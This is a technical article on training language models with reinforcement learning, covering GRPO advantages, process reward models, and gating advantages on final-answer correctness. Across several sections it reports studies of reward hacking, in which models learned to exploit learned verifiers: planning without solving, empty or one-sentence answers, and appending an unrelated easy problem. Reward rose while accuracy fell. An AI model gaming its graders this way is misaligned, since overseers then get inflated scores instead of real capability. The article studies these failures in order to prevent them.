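# Outcome-gated advantage estimation: training language models on final correctness when learned verifiers make mistakes

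## Terminal checks, learned verifiers and how advantages are computed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models mostly in mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can test the result. The feedback often comes from both a check of the final result, such as a comparison with the answer key, and a second model that reads the attempt and judges it, sometimes incorrectly.

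Outcome-gated advantage estimation handles that situation by using only the check of the final result to determine which attempts the update reinforces, so a mistaken judgement from the second model cannot change that selection. The term describes a design rule that many methods follow, some strictly and some only in part, and is not an established name for one algorithm.

### From a rollout to an update

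A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rollout is one complete attempt at a prompt, from the first token to the final answer. At the end the rollout earns a reward, in the simplest case 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody can differentiate an answer key, so training has no direct way to compute how a small change in the parameters would change the reward. The policy gradient gets round this by sampling rollouts and adjusting the probabilities of the tokens in them ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training):

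$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ are the parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of token $a_t$ after the text so far, $s_t$. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the step along that direction, so a positive advantage makes the token more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero leaves its probability unchanged.

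Setting $A_t$ equal to the reward is valid but noisy. One more success on a prompt that the model solves nine times in ten tells us little, yet it would get the same push as a success on a prompt the model almost never solves. Practical methods therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token being updated, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so pushing all of them by the same amount cancels out on average. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) work through the algebra in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* and arrive at the method that most of this literature uses.

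That method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a critic, a second network that predicts the expected final reward from a partial rollout, and take the baseline from it. GRPO drops the critic. The model produces a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, and the group's mean reward is the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

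Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take eight rollouts, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive numbers exactly balance the six negative ones, as they always do within a group. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65 and the seven failures −0.38 each, so a rare success earns a bigger push. (These figures divide the squared deviations by $G$, the convention in *HaPRL* (2026), a method for training visual search agents. Code that divides by $G-1$ gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the group with two correct.)

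The formula gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the filler in a correct solution gains probability along with the decisive step. In a uniform group, where all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero because no reward differs from the mean. GRPO also clips large updates and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Mishra and colleagues set both aside because neither changes the advantage.

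### Who does the grading

The formula works with any reward, including one from a terminal check, which tests the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes answer checkers from execution-based checkers. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Execution-based checkers run a program against unit tests or check a proof with a proof assistant.

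A learned verifier is a model, either trained or just prompted for the task, that reads a solution and outputs a verdict, a score or a critique. One that scores individual steps is called a process reward model (PRM). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a well-known PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities. A single step scored at 0.1 therefore limits the whole solution to a score of at most 0.1, even if that step is actually correct.

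The terminology can be confusing. Many papers call the terminal check "the verifier"; *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this and treats the PRM as separate. The distinction between the terminal check and the PRM is also not always clear, since HaPRL's terminal check is itself a language model, frozen during training, that compares the agent's answer with a reference.

Still, programmatic tests do differ from learned verifiers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a programmatic test as "checked rather than predicted", whereas a PRM remains opaque and open to gaming. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that when the verifier is a trained model instead of a compiler, maximising its score is mathematically an adversarial attack on it. This contrast slightly overstates the reliability of programmatic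 checks. Unit tests miss some bugs, and a string comparison can reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", although a trained model can be wrong in far more ways.

### What a wrong judgement looks like

In a short example problem, a coat costs $80, and the shop cuts the price by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. A correct solution finds the final price in two steps: 80 × 0.75 = 60, then 60 × 1.25 = 75.

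Suppose an $80 price is cut by 25% and then raised by 25%, and a rollout correctly computes $60 and then $75. If a learned verifier marks the second step wrong, claiming that 25% of 80 is 20 and so the price should return to $80, it has reported an error that doesn't exist, which is called a hallucinated error. Suppose another rollout computes the $60 correctly but reasons that a 25% rise cancels a 25% cut, and answers $80. If the verifier passes it, that is a missed error. A terminal check that compares each answer with 75 grades both rollouts correctly, but it gives the second one zero, with no credit for its correct first step. This loss of detail is the main reason to use a learned verifier.

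A missed error is usually called a false positive (accepting something wrong), and a hallucinated error a false negative (rejecting something right). *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls the same pair "under-critical" and "over-critical". The critique prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025) reverses the usual meaning, using "false positive" for a correct step marked incorrect. It also lists a subtler fault, in which the label is right but the explanation is wrong.

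When a verifier appears to hallucinate an error, the error is sometimes real. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports a manual review of cases where a verifier rejected a proof that the benchmark listed as correct. When the verifier was GPT-5 mini or a stronger model, most of the rejections identified critical errors that the human annotators had missed. Many smaller models, however, rejected many proofs without good reason.

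The pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than how often it errs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, it is independent of the prompt and of what the model wrote. If a verifier randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more. Gupta and Joshi show that with a mean baseline, the learning signal shrinks by the same factor.

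A systematic error depends on the prompt and the output. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built checkers with such errors. One rejects correct answers that contain a certain LaTeX bracket, and another accepts any output that contains the word "python". The error rates of such a checker change during training, because the model can learn to avoid the bracket or to write the word.

An exploitable error is a false positive that the model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add a practical condition, that the model must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The trigger then earns reward, the update makes it more common, and more rollouts collect the unearned reward. A low error rate at the start of training is therefore little assurance that the rate will stay low. False negatives don't grow this way, because the model loses reward when it triggers them and so tends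 to move away from them. In the coat example, the missed error is the mistake that can grow.

### The gate

For rollout $i$, $c_i$ is the terminal check's result and $v_i$ is the learned verifier's output. Under strict outcome gating, every advantage in the group depends only on $c_1,\dots,c_G$. Replacing each $v_i$ with a random number would therefore leave the advantages unchanged for the same rollouts. Ordinary GRPO with an answer check as its only reward already meets this definition, so the strict form needs no new machinery.

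The two coat solutions form one group. If the faulty verifier determines the reward, the correct $75 solution gets 0 and the wrong $80 solution gets 1. The GRPO advantages are then −1 and +1, so the update makes the correct solution less likely and the wrong one more likely. If the terminal check determines the reward instead, the signs are reversed, regardless of the verifier's comments.

In a looser form, the terminal check determines the sign of the advantage while something else adjusts its size. A partial gate is looser still, and includes $v_i$ in the advantage only under a condition set by the terminal check. Knowing where the learned verifier's output enters training helps show how strictly a method is gated. There are five common places.

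- It can be the reward. *DeepSeekMath* tried this both with one score per rollout and with a PRM, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. There is no gate here.
- It can be the baseline, as when a critic's estimate $V(s_t)$ comes off the final reward. With rewards of 0 or 1 and estimates between 0 and 1, a correct rollout can never get a negative advantage, so the terminal check keeps the sign. That changes if the critic's estimate also stands in for the final reward, giving $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, make a substitution of this kind deliberately, over long chunks of text, on problems where the critic has been accurate. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a PRM in a similar role.
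- It can be text inside the rollout. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, have a verifier write feedback on a draft; the model revises, and only the correctness of the final version earns reward. The advantages stay strictly gated even though the verifier has influenced what the model wrote.
- It can rank the correct answers. HaPRL multiplies the result of the answer check by a process score, so wrong answers get zero and right ones compete on quality.
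- It can be a fallback. Agrawal and colleagues consult the PRM only if every rollout in the group has failed, and otherwise use plain GRPO.

Papers use different names for these ideas. *What Broke & Why* (2026) has a "correctness-gated reward", built on a correctness score that allows partial credit. *H²R* (2026) has a "hard gate" that gives a correct answer a reward between 0.6 and 1, depending on its process score, and gives a wrong answer zero. *StructReward* (2026) multiplies its process term by final-answer correctness and calls the result a gated total reward. *TACO* (2026) has the most similar term, "Outcome-Gated Advantage Routing", but uses it for a different method, in which the effect of a tool call determines which parts of a rollout receive the final-answer advantage.

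### How the choice arose

Work on what to grade predates GRPO. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, compared with 22.3% for a model trained to imitate full human solutions. But among solutions with a correct answer, 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model.

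Learned verifiers also worked well as a training signal in the same experiments. Selecting solutions by a reward model's score led to fewer wrong answers than selecting by the final answer itself, 13.8% against 16.6% in one matched pair. However, the pressure on the reward model was light, because Uesato and colleagues ran only five rounds of expert iteration, which samples many solutions, keeps the preferred ones and fine-tunes on those.

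Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then made the strongest early case for grading steps. They trained a PRM on 800,000 human labels of individual steps and used it to pick the best of many sampled solutions. This solved 78.2% of a subset of the harder MATH benchmark, more than when a reward model trained only on final results did the picking. They deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the PRM, so the experiment did not test the effect of doing so.

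*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model inside GRPO in 2024 and reported gains. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the same company, instead trained a reasoning model with only rule-based rewards. One reward was for a correct answer or passing tests, and the other was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers did not use neural reward models to grade outcomes or steps on reasoning tasks, because they had seen such models fall to reward hacking (high reward without the intended work) in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. They still used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which have no answer key, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in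 the final stage because they had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

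## How a learned verifier's mistakes damage training when it sets the reward

DeepSeek's developers gave reward hacking as a reason for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Several groups have since trained language models with a learned verifier's scores as the only reward. In most of these runs, the reward kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving, and in the worst of them accuracy fell almost to zero.

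### The feedback loop

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times and gets it wrong every time. A terminal check gives all eight rollouts a reward of zero, so the update does nothing. If a learned verifier sets the reward instead and wrongly passes one long, confidently worded solution, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would have received.

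Giving the wrong solution a lower score would not reduce its advantage. If the verifier gives it 0.5, or any other positive score, and gives the others 0, its advantage is still +2.65, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale.

The update makes the long, confident style more common in the next rollouts. Once four answers in a group of eight have it and pass, each gets an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The style can spread until all eight pass. The rewards are then uniform again, this time all 1, so every advantage is zero. The reward can no longer correct the model, even if every answer is wrong.

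Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, proposed this loop to explain a collapse that they recorded in detail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 mathematics problems with GRPO and groups of eight. The only reward came from a prompted judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which read each whole solution next to a reference solution and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. (They call the judge a PRM, although it does not score individual steps.)

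Over the first 300 training steps, accuracy on OlympiadBench competition problems rose to 44.0%, close to the 46.3% peak of a run that used an answer check. Then responses began to lengthen and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the training reward approached its maximum of 1.0.

On 500 solutions that the model wrote before this training, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 91.2% of the time. Agreement was 94.6% where the final answer was right, which implies about 85% where it was wrong. But the collapsed model no longer wrote solutions like those. On one hard problem, it began all three sampled responses sensibly, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens it drifted into the same simple, unrelated exercise and answered that instead. On easier problems, the model still did about as well as before.

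The evidence for the loop itself is indirect. Tan and colleagues say only that their observations are "consistent with" it, since length rose before accuracy fell. One of their control experiments comes closer to testing it. They kept the advantage from the answer check and added a second one that favoured longer responses. Accuracy ended at 1.7% when they compared all rollouts on length and at 40.5% when they compared only the correct ones, against 43.0% for the answer check alone. Most of the damage therefore came from including wrong rollouts in the length comparison.

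### Rising reward without rising accuracy

This kind of failure can also happen without group normalisation. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM estimated how likely each action was to lead to success. Choudhury fitted it to the outcomes of 10,000 of the agent's own rollouts, so its scores were initially based on real results.

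The training method was online DPO, which compares two responses and shifts probability towards the one with the higher score. It uses no group mean, but a bad action that outscores a good one still gains probability. The success rate began to fall after 400 steps and dropped from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising.

Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success, by training several PRMs on different parts of the data. All their scores rose together, so the ensemble did not reveal the problem. Retraining the PRM on rollouts from the updated agent did help, and success went from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. This fits the idea that a PRM becomes less reliable as the agent moves away from the behaviour the PRM was trained on.

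Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured how much of the extra reward came from style. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 competition problems, with a PRM's score as the reward. With one PRM, Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

They then reworded the trained model's solutions to held-out AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The PRM's mean score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain from training. The other 57% remained, but with accuracy this low it can hardly reflect better reasoning. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores by only 0.02 on average under the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of this PRM. Training had apparently steered the model towards phrasing that the PRM overrates.

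A second PRM, which looks for the first wrong step, failed faster. Its reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps because the model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The PRM gave this sentence full reward because it contains no mistake.

These problems were far too hard for the model from the start, so checking its answers would have found few successes to reinforce. The experiment therefore shows reward rising without accuracy, whereas Tan and colleagues' run shows a capable model losing an ability.

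### How combining step scores adds new weaknesses

A process reward model (PRM) gives many scores per rollout, and the model being trained can also exploit the rule for combining them. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tried this with a PRM trained on human labels of reasoning steps, and the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training.

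In one of their training examples, the response had three planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, followed by six solution steps that included errors. Summing the step rewards made the planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. Repeated over many examples, this teaches the model to plan without going on to solve the problem.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum, so a response scores only as high as its worst step and extra good steps add nothing. Hacking then began at about training step 270. The best checkpoint they saved averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 of a model trained on an answer check, and runs with the PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps to match that model's accuracy on one benchmark. Training on a learned verifier can evidently improve a model a lot before hacking begins, but someone has to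 stop the run in time, and the PRM's score doesn't show when to stop.

They describe three forms of hacking:

- The model plans without solving, as in the example above.
- It writes everything as one very long step. This came from a baseline that penalised responses with more steps.
- It writes no real steps at all, only a pleasantry or an empty response. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so it cannot penalise a missing solution.

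*ScalePRM* reports related failures with verifiers that write out their judgements. When the fraction of steps judged correct made up 40% of the reward, the model split simple operations into many small steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. When each step's reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the model put the whole solution into a single step.

The worst failure did not depend on step scores. Without rules on response format, the model learned to append a different problem that it could already solve, and the verifier judged that one instead. With two of the three verifiers, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to near zero. This resembles the drift into an unrelated exercise that Tan and colleagues saw, although the two groups used different judges.

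### Why false positives do more harm

In all of these failures the model found something wrong or empty that the verifier accepted. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, give a mathematical reason to worry about this kind of error most. Their theorem concerns best-of-N selection, in which a model makes $N$ attempts and the verifier picks one that it accepts. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the chance that the chosen one is right approaches

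$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as $N$ grows. With half the attempts right and a false-positive rate of 20%, the limit is 83%. Further attempts cannot raise it, because they add wrongly accepted answers in the same proportion as right ones. If the verifier makes only false negatives, the limit is 100%, and rejecting good answers just means that more attempts are needed.

The theorem covers each type of error separately. When both occur, false negatives also lower the ceiling. In the same example, the ceiling falls to 71% if the verifier also rejects half of the correct answers.

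For reinforcement learning, there is only a theoretical argument. When training maximises a reward while penalising drift from a reference model, the known optimum multiplies the original probability of each step by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the step's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Inflating a wrong step's score therefore raises its probability exponentially. Taken alone, the formula also implies that a right step scored too low loses probability just as fast.

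In practice, false negatives do less harm than false positives because the model tends to stop producing the correct solutions that the verifier rejects, and most problems have other acceptable solutions it can produce instead.

PRMs also tend to make the more harmful kind of error, which is accepting incorrect steps. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution incorrect. A model trained to label such steps one at a time can do well by accepting most of them. Agrawal and colleagues list one PRM that accepts 95% of correct steps on PRMBench but also 69% of incorrect ones.

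PRISM tries to remedy this by training the PRM on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, after the same partial solution. Some of the wrong ones are later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. Without new human labels, this cut the false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepts, from 69.3% to 47.1%. At that rate, a model in training would still find many wrong steps that the PRM accepts.

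### Harder problems

The same formula partly explains why a PRM's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right on hard problems. If the same verifier still has a 20% false-positive rate but only one attempt in twenty is right, the share of accepted answers that are right drops from 83% to 21%, because there are more wrong answers for it to accept.

Verifiers' error rates also vary between problem sets. In ProcessBench, a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or state that there is none, and it receives a score from 0 to 100. *ScalePRM* lists scores for Skywork-PRM-7B, an open process reward model, of 70.8 on grade-school problems and 21.0 on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH set. Another model's score falls from 68.2 to 44.3 between the same two sets.

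The PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) found the first error in 44% of flawed grade-school solutions and 34% of flawed Omni-MATH ones. It accepted 89% of the correct grade-school solutions but only 48% of the correct Omni-MATH ones. Judging a step in a hard proof presumably takes much of the skill needed to write it. The decline can be smaller, though, since ScalePRM's best verifier falls only from 72.0 to 65.7.

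### When training on a learned verifier went well

*ScalePRM* also provides the strongest evidence in favor of using a learned verifier as the reward. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems, once with an answer check as the reward and once with a learned verifier that had never seen the true answers. The model trained with the verifier averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the answer check and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Some of these benchmarks are so small that a few lucky answers could change the score (one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points), but the verifier still leads by about 45.2% to 41.4% when scores are averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

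The verifier explained its judgement of each step before giving a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which was probably one of several contributing factors. A version that judged the steps without explanations reached 44.1%, no real improvement on the answer check, so the explanations seem to matter. The version with explanations was slightly worse at finding errors on ProcessBench, though, scoring 65.7 against 67.5.

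The verifier was also twice the size of the model it graded. To produce its training labels, a still larger model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. The voted labels matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check.

The reward was also simple, with each rollout getting 1 or 0 from the final verdict. The paper calls it "process-aware", but the step judgements never entered the advantage directly, so adding or merging steps gained nothing. The verdict counted only if the response passed fixed format rules, which required one answer, in the right place, with nothing after it. An ordinary program checked these rules without using the right answer, and this blocked the exploit that otherwise led to the near-zero accuracy described above with the same verifier.

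Gadetsky and colleagues had success with a different kind of PRM, trained without human labels or true answers. They measured the probability that a general-purpose language model assigned to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, with about 13 solutions in its context at once, and trained the PRM to choose the most probable marks. They then used the PRM's scores as the only reward, applying Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule. Two Qwen2.5-Math models completed training with no sign of hacking in three runs each, and the smaller one scored about 4 points higher on average than its counterpart trained with an answer check.

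A PRM with the same design, but trained on human labels, failed within 50 training steps on the larger of those models. To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM in the standard supervised way, but on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. A model trained against this new PRM no longer collapsed into empty responses, which suggests that the pattern of the labels matters more than how the PRM is trained. The model still hacked the reward by writing its full solution as one long step.

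The unsupervised PRM was also hacked. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, hacking began at about step 100, and the model learned to write one correct opening step and stop. The PRM scored these fragments at 0.94 or higher, although any answer check would have given them zero.

Mixing in some true answers may not be enough to prevent this. Cheng and colleagues added an answer-check reward to the PRM's reward on 10% of the problems. On the rest, the PRM alone still determined which rollouts the update reinforced. Training was stable and produced their best model, with an average of 53.3. But when Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same mixture, every model trained with the human-labelled PRM still hacked it, in one case earlier than without the answers. Cheng and colleagues' summed version also collapsed at step 25, whether or not it included the answer-check reward.

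## Why advantages taken only from the final result block those mistakes

In the failed runs, the verifier's mistakes reached the model through the advantages, as an example with four rollouts shows. Suppose the terminal check passes solutions A and B and fails C and D. A learned verifier scores them 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, so it underrates A, which is correct, and overrates C, which is wrong. The table gives the GRPO advantages for three choices of reward.

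| Solution | Terminal check | Verifier score | Advantage, score as reward | Advantage, check as reward | Advantage, sum as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | −0.82 | +1 | +0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | +1.15 | +1 | +1.36 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | +0.82 | −1 | −0.40 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −1.15 | −1 | −1.36 |

When the scores are the reward, the update makes A less likely and C more likely, but when the terminal check is the reward, it correctly does the opposite.

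Adding the two rewards gets all four signs right in this group, but only with some weights. If the verifier's score counts more than twice as much as the check, A and C have the wrong signs again.

Giving the verifier's scores a small weight does not solve the problem either. If all four solutions fail, only the verifier's scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels their weight, as it did for the lone accepted solution in the feedback loop. The verifier's scores alone therefore determine the advantages on prompts that the model always fails, where any approval is wrong.

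### What a verifier score adds to the update

Let $c$ be the terminal check's result for a rollout, $v_1,\dots,v_K$ the scores that a fixed learned verifier gives its steps, and $w$ the weight on those scores. If the reward is $c + w\sum_k v_k$, the average policy-gradient update, before any division by the standard deviation, has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[c] \;+\; w\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k v_k\Big]$$

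This follows from an old identity that Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, restate for language models. For any function $F$ of a sampled text $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,F(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[F(y)]$$

The derivation does not depend on what $F$ measures, so the second part of the update pushes the model towards a higher expected verifier score, whether or not that score reflects correctness.

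*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes training in which an imperfect verifier supplies the only reward. It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and it treats training as a smooth process without sampling noise. Under these assumptions, the probability of acceptance, $p$, never falls, but the probability of a correct answer can. That probability is $p(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For example, if $p$ rises from 60% to 70% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, the reward increases but the probability of a correct answer drops from 54% to 49%.

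Their analysis also gives a formal version of the feedback loop that Tan and colleagues proposed. Accepted wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so, other things being equal, the update pushes harder towards them as they become more common. A second effect can strengthen or oppose this push, depending on whether the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over right ones. The share of accepted wrong answers can therefore keep growing, but it will not always do so.

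Some verifier errors don't cause this problem. If the error has the same average for every solution to a prompt, as with pure random noise or a verifier that marks all geometry solutions 0.2 too low, its expected value is constant and has zero gradient, so the error can only add variance. If the error depends only on whether the answer is correct, the update keeps its direction but shrinks, as in the earlier example of a verifier that randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones.

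An error that depends on other features of the text pushes the model towards those features. For example, Egashira and colleagues' checker accepts anything containing the word "python". Its score equals $c$, plus 1 for each wrong answer that contains the word. The extra term in the update is exactly the gradient of the probability of writing a wrong answer that contains "python".

If the reward comes only from the terminal check, $w$ is zero, so the second part disappears whatever kind of error the learned verifier makes.

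### Why a bad baseline adds no bias

The learned verifier can still enter the advantage as a baseline. Let $b(s_t)$ be any number computed from the prefix $s_t$, which is the prompt and the text before the token in question. Its average contribution to the update at that token is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

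*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for language models. For example, suppose two possible next tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and one parameter shifts probability between them. The derivative of the log-probability is +0.3 for the first token and −0.7 for the second. Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and it stays zero when both derivatives are multiplied by the same baseline.

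The proof doesn't require the baseline to be accurate, because the critic's error cancels on average over the model's possible next tokens. A critic that is badly wrong about a prefix still makes the updates noisier, and it can change the size of any single update a lot. For example, a correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.1 if the critic predicts 0.9, but +0.9 if it predicts 0.1.

The critic can also have information that the model lacks, such as a reference solution. A reference solution is safe to give the critic because it does not depend on the token that the model is about to write. Wen and colleagues mention two recent methods, Le Critique and BPCO, that give the critic such information and still compute advantages from the final reward.

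The common mistake is to use the PRM's overall score of the finished rollout as the baseline, subtracting it from the terminal result so that the model gets credit for doing better than the PRM expected. The finished rollout includes the token whose advantage is being estimated. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, a 2017 note on this problem, shows that the proof fails because the baseline now varies with $a$ and so cannot move outside the sum.

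In the two-token example, let the baseline be 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. Its average contribution is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 instead of zero. Subtracting this baseline makes the first token less likely even if both tokens lead to the same reward.

For a whole rollout with score $v$, the advantage $c - v$ gives an average update of $\nabla\mathbb{E}[c] - \nabla\mathbb{E}[v]$. The second term pushes the model towards solutions that the verifier scores low. In the group of four, solution A would get an advantage of +0.7 and B only +0.1, although both are correct. With a perfect verifier, $c - v$ would always be zero and the model would learn nothing.

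This kind of mistake is easy to miss. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined the code behind several methods with action-dependent baselines and reported gains in learning. Subtle implementation choices had biased the gradients, and the gains came from that bias rather than from reducing variance without bias, as claimed.

GRPO's group mean slightly breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the rollout it is subtracted from, because it includes that rollout's own reward. This changes only the scale of the expected gradient. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gradient becomes $(G-1)/G$ times the true one, or three quarters of it in a group of four. Using the mean of the other rollouts' rewards removes this factor, and Liu and colleagues note that adjusting the learning rate has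 the same effect.

### When a critic becomes more than a baseline

Many actor-critic methods (methods that train a critic alongside the model) use the critic for more than a baseline. The standard recipe is generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. It has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For a language model that gets one reward $r$ at the end, and a token with $n$ more tokens after it, the advantage without discounting is

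$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n}\lambda^{l-1}\,V(s_{t+l}) \;+\; \lambda^{n} r \;-\; V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the critic's estimate of the expected final reward. The first two terms form a weighted average of the critic's later estimates and the actual result, and the last term is the baseline. At $\lambda=1$ the later estimates drop out, leaving $r - V(s_t)$. When $\lambda<1$, the later estimates affect the advantage. They all depend on the token being evaluated, so the baseline proof does not apply to them.

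A wrong solution might have three steps, each treated as one action. The critic estimates the chance of success at 0.5 at the start and 0.4 after the first step. The second step contains a persuasive error, and the estimate rises to 0.9. The third step gives the wrong answer, so the final reward is 0.

- At $\lambda=1$, the three advantages are −0.5, −0.4 and −0.9. The critic affects their size, but the failed check makes all of them negative.
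- At $\lambda=0$, each step gets only the change in the critic's estimate, so the advantages are −0.1, +0.5 and −0.9. The update reinforces the persuasive error.

A $\lambda$ of 0.95 is unsafe when the actions are tokens, even though the second step's advantage changes sign at a $\lambda$ of about 0.56. The weight on the actual result is $\lambda^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens still to come. For a token with 100 more after it, that weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so more than 99% of the weighted average comes from the critic. Reasoning rollouts often run to thousands of tokens.

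Schulman and colleagues prove that $\lambda=1$ gives an unbiased estimate however inaccurate the critic is, but lower values are guaranteed to do so only if the critic is exactly right. This result is for the discounted objective, and discounting can introduce its own bias. They still got their best results on robot control with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, because a slightly biased estimate can be worth using if it is much less noisy.

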